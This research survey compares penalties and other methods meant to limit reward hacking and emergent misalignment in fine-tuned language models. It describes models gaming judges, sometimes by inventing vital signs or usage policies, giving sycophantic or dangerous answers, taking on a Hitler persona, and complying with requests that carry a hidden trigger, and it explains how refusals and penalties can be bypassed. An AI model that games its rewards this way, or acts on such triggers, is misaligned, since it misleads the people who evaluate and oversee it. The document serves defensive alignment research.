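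Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny network that learned single-digit multiplication. It had only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. The hack fraction, which is the share of rewarded answers that are wrong, averaged over problems, began at about 0.13. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training without a KL penalty lowered the hack fraction by 0.104, and accuracy reached 97.8%. With λ = 0.3, the hack fraction didn't change and accuracy reached only 82.1%. Hacks account for at most 13 of the 18 percentage points of error, so the penalty must also have preserved some wrong answers that the checker rejects.

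Without the penalty, training reduced hacking because all the problems shared the same weights. When the checker rejected a wrong answer on many problems, training made that answer less likely everywhere, including on the one problem where it earned a reward. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, training instead amplified the hack, under several optimizers and learning rates. So a KL penalty helps when training without it would worsen the reference model's mix of answers, and hurts when that training would improve the mix. The network had only about 100,000 weights and learned its hacks from planted examples, so the results could differ in a language model.

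### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

There are too many possible responses to sum over, so training estimates the KL divergence from samples. For a sampled output y, usually a single token, let ℓ = log(π(y)/π₀(y)). The table shows what happens on average when a developer adds each of the three common estimators to the loss and differentiates it, using samples from the current model.

| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient |
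|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | ℓ | KL(π‖π₀) | Zero |
| K2 | ½ℓ² | Generally not the KL divergence | Gradient of KL(π‖π₀) |
| K3 | ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1 | KL(π‖π₀) | Gradient of KL(π₀‖π) |

An estimator can give the correct KL value but the wrong gradient because the weights affect its average in two ways, through ℓ and through which outputs the model produces. Differentiating the formula for a fixed sample captures only the effect through ℓ. For K1, the result is the gradient of log π(y), which averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) therefore treats K1 in the loss as equivalent to having no KL penalty, apart from some added noise. The training logs would still show the correct KL divergence. The paper also shows that subtracting K1 from the reward instead gives the correct gradient.

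GRPO usually puts K3 in the loss, which gives the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π) instead of KL(π‖π_ref). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same result. The difference matters for rare outputs. K2 multiplies the gradient of log π(y) by ℓ, where ℓ = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), while K3 multiplies it by 1 − exp(−ℓ), which is always below 1. For an output that has become 10,000 times as likely, K2's multiplier is 9.2 and K3's is 0.9999.

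In the earlier example, where a set of outputs rises from one in a million to 1%, the true KL divergence has a slope of 0.091 with respect to the log-odds of the set. K3's slope is 0.010, about a ninth as large. K3 therefore discourages this kind of change much less than the KL formula implies, although it has a stronger effect than the true KL when a model has almost stopped producing outputs that used to be common. Liu and colleagues trained with GRPO, and if they used its standard penalty, their results are weaker evidence about a true KL penalty of the same weight.

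*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes an estimator that combines K3's value with K2's gradient. This corrects the gradient when the samples come from the current model. Training often reuses samples from a slightly older version, which biases K2's gradient too, though usually less than the other estimators' gradients.

### Replacing KL with χ² divergence

A correct gradient still leaves rare changes cheap. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a penalty based on the χ² divergence,

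χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio π/π₀, whereas χ² divergence averages the ratio itself, so an output that has become 10,000 times as likely counts as 10,000 instead of 9.2. In the example, the χ² divergence is about 0.01²/0.000001, or 100. It is also about 100 in the other two rows of the table, where the KL divergence falls towards zero, so making the outputs rarer does not lower a χ² penalty.

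This protection also depends on the tail. If the Pareto exponent were 1.5, the error would have infinite variance, and the χ² divergence could also tend to zero while the gain in reward stayed the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume finite variances and a proxy that has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

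where each gain is measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. Suppose r is 0.8, the χ² divergence is 1 and the proxy reward has risen by 0.9 standard deviations. The true reward must then have risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. With a χ² divergence of 100, the proxy would have to rise by more than 6 standard deviations to guarantee any improvement. The theorem doesn't promise that training can find a policy with a positive guarantee, and a developer who can't observe the true reward can only estimate r.

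Laidlaw and colleagues also state their theorem in terms of occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Standard KL penalties instead compare the actions that two policies would take in the same situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the reference in its actions, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

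Calculating an occupancy divergence exactly is impractical, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and used its output to estimate the probability ratio. They subtracted a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward and alternated between training the classifier and the policy. Their five environments each had a proxy that training could exploit:

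- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed. Cars blocked the on-ramps so that motorway traffic could flow freely, leaving other drivers stuck.
- In pandemic control, the proxy omitted the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose control, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In human-feedback training, a small reward model served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.
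- In a grid world, a robot had to water tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler made them all appear watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher numbers are better.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
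| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Human feedback | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as actions | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In glucose control, nearly all of the further improvement came from comparing occupancy instead of actions, and using χ² instead of KL added little. χ² made the larger difference in the tomato world. In human-feedback training, the advantage of χ² was small compared with the variation between runs. KL did slightly better than χ² in the pandemic simulation when Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the states that policies reached.

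Choosing the best weight required the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have. χ² was less sensitive to the weight, so it is more practical than the table alone suggests. But χ² relies on a learned classifier, which is a weakness for very rare outputs because the reference samples may contain no examples for the classifier to learn how rare they are.

### Gradient regularisation

Another approach steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate, without limiting how far the model moves. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that hacks often occupy sharp peaks of the proxy reward. For example, a judge might accept a wrong answer because of one odd piece of formatting, but reject it after a small change. If the true reward varies smoothly, a steep rise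 in the proxy between similar answers must be partly error.

Their method penalises the squared length of the reward's gradient with respect to the weights, which favours flatter regions. It estimates how the gradient's length changes by comparing gradients at two nearby settings of the weights, as in the calculation of Hg for curvature coupling. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so the method adds little computing time. In one experiment, the update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

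Ackermann and colleagues compared the method with KL penalties on Qwen2.5 models. For the reward model, the table shows the trained model's win rate against reference answers. For the other two signals, it shows accuracy on school maths problems.

| Training signal | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
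| Reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Fixed rules | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rules | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The KL penalty helped most with the language-model judge, which the 1.5-billion-parameter model otherwise learned to exploit almost completely. With fixed rules that check the answer and its format, the penalty did not help the larger model and held back the smaller one. This is consistent with some developers' decision to drop KL penalties when using rule-based rewards. Gradient regularisation did best in every row, but the model that judged the win rates also supplied the reward model's preference data, so the evaluation may share some of the reward model's errors.

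In the runs with a language-model judge, the gradient grew when hacking began, so its size might also serve as a warning. But the argument that links flatness to accuracy assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that a proxy might be wrong in some flat regions. The invented usage policies in Liu and colleagues' experiment could be an example. The trained model used that strategy consistently across more than 100 examples, and it still worked after the judge's instructions were reworded, so a small change to the answer might not lower the score either.

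Ackermann and colleagues found a similar benefit from periodically replacing the KL penalty's reference model with the current model. On a summarisation task, these resets raised Pythia-1B's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and a weaker penalty with a fixed reference didn't do as well. The researchers attribute the gain to flatter solutions. The drawback for safety is that the penalty no longer measures distance from the original model, so small departures can add up over successive resets.

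### Pessimistic reward models

Xu and colleagues correct the reward itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly searches for responses the model may overrate. For each prompt, PET samples several responses from a base model and selects the one with the highest reward. It then trains the reward model to score that response lower relative to a typical one, while still predicting the human preferences in the original dataset. A response keeps a high score only if lowering the score would make those predictions worse.

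Selecting responses with the resulting reward provably does nearly as well as selecting them with any other reward, as long as the preference data adequately cover the responses that other reward would select. The proof assumes a bounded reward and a class of reward models that includes the true one.

In the summarisation experiment, training on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty gave a win rate of 40.8% at a divergence of 114 nats. Adding a KL penalty reduced the divergence to 11.6 nats and the win rate to 36.0%. A large KL divergence therefore does not by itself indicate reward hacking. If the reward is accurate enough, training can improve a model while moving it far from the reference model, and a KL penalty then prevents useful changes.

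The practical gain over ordinary training was small on this task, since an ordinary reward with a KL penalty had already reached 40.2%. When the task was to write positive film reviews, where the true reward was known, PET scored 98.3 and the ordinary method scored 91.8. PET may offer less protection against very rare errors, because Xu and colleagues typically sampled 64 responses per prompt, which will almost never include a one-in-a-million output.

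### Envelope sampling

The same problem affects developers who ask experts to check a judge before training against it. If the experts see only typical outputs, they will rarely encounter the ones the judge overrates most. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs the experts should label instead.

One upper bound on the loss from using an imperfect reward is the product of three quantities: 1/(2λ), the variance of the remaining error over the distribution from which outputs are drawn for labelling, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a relevant trained model to its probability of being selected for labelling. If training makes some outputs 10,000 times as likely and experts label samples from the original model, the coverage factor is at least 10,000.

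The proposed solution, envelope sampling, considers every reward function within a certain distance of the current judge's. For each output, it finds the highest probability that training on any of these rewards could give it, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Sampling from this distribution minimises the worst-case coverage factor. In practice, one can train a model against the current judge, sample from it, and accept its less likely outputs more often than its more likely ones.

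Dandapanthula and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which the judge overrates K bad outputs that together have probability ε under the original model. Finding them takes on the order of K log K labels with envelope sampling, but about 1/ε times as many when sampling from the original model.

The results of a test of sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) closely matched this prediction. A Qwen model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Dandapanthula and colleagues allowed only the correct answer and the user's answer, which let them calculate the optimal policy exactly. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, while the optimal policy at λ = 0.25 was wrong 37.7% of the time despite the KL penalty. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the original model's answers left the error rate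 above 33%, while 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 with the original model.

They also trained a model to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation and overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as blood pressure readings. A stronger model rewrote the judge's scoring instructions after seeing only eight labelled notes.

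| Model | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Reference quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after envelope sampling | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the rise in invented readings but barely improved on the original model's quality. A language model supplied the reference scores instead of physicians, so errors it shared with the judge could have gone unnoticed. The method also assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's score, which developers usually can't verify. If the judge is wrong by more than that, the envelope may give too little weight to some of the outputs that experts most need to see.

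## Penalties computed on too narrow a set of prompts

Envelope sampling improves the choice of outputs that experts examine. Developers who penalise a model for departing from a reference model must similarly choose which prompts to compute the penalty on. The penalty restrains behaviour on other prompts only through weights that also affect behaviour on the chosen ones, so a model can match its reference closely on one set of prompts and behave quite differently on another.

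### An example with two kinds of prompt

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice. One weight, s, affects answers to all prompts, and another, a, affects only answers to medical prompts. Bad advice has strength s + a on medical prompts and s on all others. Both weights start at zero, and the task loss is (s + a − 1)².

Without a penalty, gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5, so the bad advice spreads at half strength to prompts outside the training data. The developer can add a penalty of 9 times the square of the advice's strength, computed on either kind of prompt.

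| Prompts used for the penalty | Bad advice on medical prompts | Bad advice on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Medical | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Other | 1 | 0 |

When the penalty is computed only on non-medical prompts, this is the original two-weight example with s and a in place of u₁ and u₂. Training confines the bad advice to medical prompts, which are never included in the penalty.

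A penalty on medical prompts reduces bad advice everywhere, but only by stopping the model from learning the task. The penalty would also be zero at s = 1 and a = −1, where the model gives bad advice about everything except medicine, but nothing in this training data pushes the model toward those values.

A developer whose data contains bad advice by accident would prefer the second row. The experiments below mostly target the third, with the narrow behaviour standing in for something that is useful in one setting and harmful elsewhere.

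### Emergent misalignment

The spread from medical prompts to others is a simple version of emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled coding tasks. These answers included dangerous medical advice and praise for Nazis.

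Kaczér and colleagues cite an explanation by Soligo and colleagues, who found that broad misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is more stable. The broad solution in the example also takes a smaller change. It has both weights at 0.5, which is 0.71 from the starting point, while the narrow solution is 1 away.

The effect can be sensitive to details of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately.

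### Penalties on the fine-tuning data

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B, using insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Two of the defences are penalties:

- The KL penalty measures departure from the original model's outputs on the fine-tuning data.
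- LDIFS measures the squared distance between the current and original activations at every fifth layer.

The others change the training inputs or activations:

- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, which leaves the weights less reason to move towards it.
- Inoculation prompting trains the model under a system prompt that tells it to be evil, and leaves that prompt out afterwards.
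- Interleaving adds general instruction data, here 5%. Interleaving++ selects examples that misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

The table averages their results over the four datasets. "Narrow misalignment" is the rate on held-out questions from the training subject. A high rate means the model learned its task.

| Method | Broad misalignment (%) | Narrow misalignment (%) | Incoherent answers to broad questions (%) |
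|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Interleaving++ | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment but also nearly halved the narrow misalignment, as the example would suggest. The results for bad medical advice at different penalty strengths show this trade-off in more detail.

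| λ | Broad misalignment (%) | Narrow misalignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

In the example, both kinds of bad advice shrink in proportion, but here the broad kind falls first. At λ = 0.03 it has halved with no loss in task performance. The scoring threshold may partly explain this, because a mildly affected answer can rise back above 30 while a strongly affected one stays below it.

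LDIFS made little difference at any strength from 0.01 to 1.0. It didn't hold back the narrow behaviour either, so the penalty may have been too weak, and the result isn't good evidence of circumvention.

The KL penalty and persona-vector steering also impaired learning on some harmless tasks. When Kaczér and colleagues taught the model arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, it reached 30% to 38% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning but only 0% to 1% with the KL penalty. On questions in Faroese, a language the model had probably seen little of, the KL penalty did no harm (44.6% with it, 41.6% without). Persona-vector steering didn't impair either task, but in reinforcement learning on school maths problems it cut final accuracy from 91% to 38% at the strength used in the first table.

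On Qwen2.5-32B, the KL penalty reduced average broad misalignment from 30.3% to 2.8%. Inoculation prompting reduced it to 4.5%, a much better result than on the smaller model. Most of these scores come from single runs, but in other comparisons a KL penalty also reduced misalignment at the expense of some task performance. Across six subjects, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on internal features kept more of the narrow behaviour than a KL penalty did for the same reduction in broad misalignment. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) tested KL penalties on a model that picks up misalignment from another model's outputs. The strongest penalty reduced misaligned answers from 29.6% to 3.6% but lowered task accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. The weakest lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points but left the rate of misaligned answers at 26.3%.

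### Conditional misalignment

A model that rarely shows bad behaviour on standard questions may show it more often on prompts that resemble its training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this for three ways of changing the data: diluting bad examples with good ones, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and altering the prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable. They asked the standard questions with and without cues from the training data.

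| Training data | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | Fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
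| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats | GPT-4o | Answer as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Request for class materials | Near zero | 7.1% |

For example, the model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave no misaligned answers about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, so it had learned more than how to write poisonous recipes.

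The example with two kinds of prompt can be extended to cover this case. Suppose a third kind shares half of whatever makes a prompt medical, so the model gives bad advice on it with strength s + a/2. With the penalty on other prompts, training still ends at s = 0 and a = 1, and the model gives bad advice on the third kind with strength 0.5.

The amount of misalignment that remains varies widely. After later fine-tuning on good data in this test, only about one answer in 250 was misaligned, even with the cue. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts removed misalignment from chat but left up to 70% of it on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

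All three interventions change the training data and none is a penalty. Dubiński and colleagues explicitly exclude KL penalties and steering from their study, so their rates aren't failure rates for penalties. Their results show that a model can behave well on one set of prompts and remain broadly misaligned on others, which a penalty computed on too few prompts would permit. The results also raise doubts about Interleaving++, which is a form of dilution. Kaczér and colleagues tested held-out questions from each training subject, but a better test of their KL penalty would put unrelated questions into the format of the training data.

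### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting gives the model an explanation for the bad behaviour during training. If the system prompt tells the model to be malicious, it can learn to produce insecure code with less change to its default behaviour. But the model may learn to misbehave whenever a similar prompt appears.

Dubiński and colleagues found this with GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". After training, even a prompt describing the model as a direct, honest assistant could elicit misaligned answers, although it did not do so in the original model or in one trained on secure code. In another test, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. Inoculation with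 a prompt about adopting an unexpected character suppressed this in nine of ten runs. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and the model also identified itself as Hitler at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

Restoring the inoculation prompt seems to cause less misalignment when training stays closer to the model's own behaviour. In an experiment with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 21.6% of the time with the prompt restored if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 6.3% after training on another model's answers, and 3.1% when the training data also included that model's reasoning.

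Researchers have also tried to make the trigger narrower. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that adding varied neutral prompts to the examples without the unwanted trait reduced the trait's leakage on average. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that its method reduced the trigger rate on a Qwen model to 0.1%, compared with 43.9% for ordinary inoculation. However, training with a newly invented token doesn't always stop other prompts from bringing out the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used such a token at an earlier stage of training. A prompt mentioning quarantine still raised the misalignment score from 0.21 to 0.51, and a negated version of the original inoculation prompt often brought out the behaviour too.

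### Computing the penalty on separate prompts

A developer who wants the model to learn its task can compute the KL penalty on a separate set of prompts where behaviour should stay the same. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested this in *Selective Generalization* by training Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, with about 300 examples of good conversation as the separate set. They wanted a model that gave bad advice only about medicine.

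Mixing the 300 examples into the training data slightly worsened behaviour on broad questions. Giving them more weight helped but interfered with the task. Of the seven methods compared, a KL penalty on the same examples and a method based on preferences between good and bad answers gave the best trade-offs, though no method avoided the trade-off entirely.

One likely reason KL outperforms mixing, even though both use the same examples, is that in ordinary training the model can lower its loss by memorising 300 particular answers, while the KL penalty compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Mixing can also pull the model towards somebody else's writing style, whereas the KL penalty is zero at the original model and so does not pull away from it. Consistent with this, Kaczér and colleagues found that interleaving answers written by the original 32-billion-parameter model led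 to far fewer incoherent responses than interleaving answers from the instruction dataset.

The poor result for mixing seems to conflict with the success of interleaving, but the tests differed. Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer scoring below 80 as misaligned, a much stricter standard than counting only those below 30. Their examples may also have been less varied, and they got better results with a more diverse safety dataset.

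In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors using conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model got better at maths but also began to confirm wrong answers, including on other subjects. The separate set of examples was narrower this time, containing only corrections of false claims about capital cities. KL and activation penalties on this set looked promising, and gradient projection gave the best single result, though the estimates varied widely across six runs. Only corrections about divisors prevented sycophancy on the divisor questions.

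The protection may also end once the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding that a model kept narrowly misaligned by a KL penalty became broadly misaligned after very little further training without the penalty. In the two-weight example, further training would not increase s again, because the task loss is already zero. In a real network the task loss still has some gradient, so training can return to the broad solution if it is easier to reach.

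### Choosing prompts when the risky contexts are unknown

A random sample of prompts covers rare contexts poorly. If a context makes up one prompt in a thousand, a sample of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of missing it. With 3,000 prompts the chance falls to 5%, but averaging the penalty over them still gives the context very little weight. A cue such as an unusual template from the training data may never occur in ordinary conversations.

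Developers can improve a safety set by including the contexts where misalignment is most likely to spread. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples from twelve combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. A safety set that asks for advice on a hundred subjects may therefore miss important differences between tasks. Misalignment rates were also higher on open-ended prompts, which leave more room for a coherent but harmful answer.

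Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any combination brought average misalignment close to zero. This suggests that a safety set doesn't have to match the original bad data to repair a model's general behaviour. But an average over broad prompts could still hide misalignment triggered by the kind of cue Dubiński and colleagues used.

Activations offer a way to find risky prompts before training. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) relates the harmfulness of a model's answers after training to each prompt's distance from the training prompts in the original model's activations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also used activations from before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores on individual questions afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to choose prompts for a penalty, although these studies used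 them to explain where misalignment appears.

The same idea helps with inoculated models. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five kinds of bad advice. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% under the inoculation prompt. Across many other system prompts, the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely the model's activations resembled those on the training examples, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. The method can rank existing prompts but doesn't generate new ones, and the evidence is only correlational.

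Once a developer knows the trigger, training on it can work well. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied three inoculated models that were misaligned 29% to 40% of the time when given the inoculation prompt again. They collected up to 200 of each model's answers without the prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers with it. Misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero. Paraphrases and indirect versions of the prompt, which were not used in this training, produced misaligned answers at most 4% of the time. A generic prompt asking for malice was a notable exception for two of the three datasets.

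Extending a penalty towards the training context can also interfere with the task. If the penalty in the example covers the in-between prompts as well as the other prompts, each with a weight of 9, bad advice on the in-between prompts falls from 0.5 to 0.14, but on medical prompts it falls from 1 to 0.36. A larger network might have separate parameters for the in-between prompts and avoid most of this interference, but it could also respond differently to those prompts than to similar ones that the penalty doesn't sample.

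## Anchoring the last hidden state on harmful prompts

A penalty computed on a few prompts can sometimes protect a model's behaviour on many others. Lu and colleagues rely on this in Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), their alternative to penalties on weight distance and activation drift. SBR uses only eight harmful requests and applies its penalty at one point in the network.

### The bottleneck argument

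Each time a language model generates a token, its last layer produces a vector h, the final hidden state. Every token t in the vocabulary gets the score h·w_t, where w_t is a fixed vector for that token. The model exponentiates these scores and normalizes the results to get probabilities. Many settings of the weights can produce the same h, but whatever the weights, a token is likely only if h gives it a higher score than other tokens. Lu and colleagues therefore call the final hidden state a geometric bottleneck.

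Suppose there are only two tokens, "Sorry" with the vector (1, 0) and "Sure" with the vector (0, 1). If h is (3, 1), the scores are 3 and 1, and "Sorry" has a probability of 88%. To reverse the odds, training has to change the difference between the two entries of h, however it changes the weights in earlier layers. A penalty on movement of h will increase as a result.

Before fine-tuning, SBR runs the original model on a set of harmful requests, called anchors, and stores the final hidden state at the last token of each prompt. At every training step it runs the current model on the same anchors and minimises

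total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h₀(x) is the stored state for anchor x and the average runs over the anchors. Lu and colleagues set λ to 50. Eight anchors lengthen training by about 7%.

### Results with 10% harmful data

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for 20 passes through datasets in which 10% of the examples were harmful. The rest taught one of four tasks: classifying film reviews, classifying news, solving school maths problems or following general instructions. The results in the table are averages over the four tasks. Task performance is accuracy on the first three and a win rate on the last.

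| Method | Harmful score | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Vaccine | 62.5 | 73.3 |
| Booster | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Lisa | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| DeepAlign | 25.1 | 76.0 |
| SBR | 5.7 | 78.2 |

Lisa limits weight distance, Vaccine trains the model to withstand activation drift, and DeepAlign restricts changes to the first few output tokens. On film reviews, SBR's harmful score stayed between 4.1 and 8.2 as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 30%. The score never exceeded 10.3 on Qwen2.5-7B or Gemma 1.1 7B. A single randomly chosen anchor reduced it from 67.8 to about 6.

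Lu and colleagues also tested a hidden trigger. Half of the harmful requests in the training data ended in a trigger word and were paired with compliant answers. The other half had no trigger and were paired with refusals. After plain fine-tuning, the harmful score was 3.2 without the trigger and 65.7 with it. With SBR, the scores were 1.8 and 4.7. This is a good result for SBR because the anchors don't contain the trigger, so the model could in principle have learned to comply with triggered requests without moving any anchored state. Perhaps learning such a narrow rule takes longer than the run allowed.

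### The layer test

To check that the final layer matters, Lu and colleagues moved the penalty to other layers of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30, and 5.8 at layer 32. They explain that later layers can restore what the penalty suppresses, but no layers come after layer 32.

The explanation is plausible, but the drop may have a second cause. Activations usually grow as they pass through such a network. If activations at an early layer are a tenth as large as those at the last layer, the same relative change produces a hundredth of the penalty. Unless λ was adjusted for each layer, the penalties at earlier layers were weaker as well as easier to get around.

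### Later tokens

The bottleneck argument holds for each token separately, but each token has its own final hidden state. SBR anchors only the state at the end of the prompt, which determines the first token of the answer. Later tokens have no access to that state, because attention, which carries information between positions, uses only the inputs to each layer, and the last layer's output is not an input to any layer.

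Training can therefore change the information later tokens receive while the anchored state stays fixed. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, showed that networks can learn to pass information forward this way. In an artificial task, a small network learned to compute, at one position, a number that was useful only for later predictions. They found little sign of this in GPT-2, but more in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

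The first token also reveals little about what follows. A refusal that begins "I cannot" and an offer that begins "I can" share their first word. Suppose the original model starts its answer to an anchor with "I" 95% of the time and follows it with "cannot" 99% of the time. If fine-tuning leaves the first probability unchanged and lowers the second to 10%, the chance of an answer that begins "I cannot" falls from 94% to under 10%, while SBR's penalty can stay at zero.

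Even a longer refusal opening doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples without any defence and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 32 of these, the probability of a refusal opening was above 0.9, yet 22 of the 32 answers went on to give harmful content.

### Why protecting the opening often works

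How safety training usually works helps explain SBR's low scores. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base models and found that, on harmful answers, the KL divergence between the two was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones. Forcing the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%. Six steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the chat version's rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and changed its predictions most at the first tokens.

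Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation for why safety training mainly changes how answers begin. When a model assigns probability p to the correct next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. An unexpected first word with p = 0.01 gives a gradient of size 0.99, while a later word with p = 0.95 gives only 0.05. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can already predict much of the rest, so training changes the later words less. Their theorem assumes that p approaches 1, but in the two Llama models they measured, p levelled off at around 0.5, so the effect is weaker in practice.

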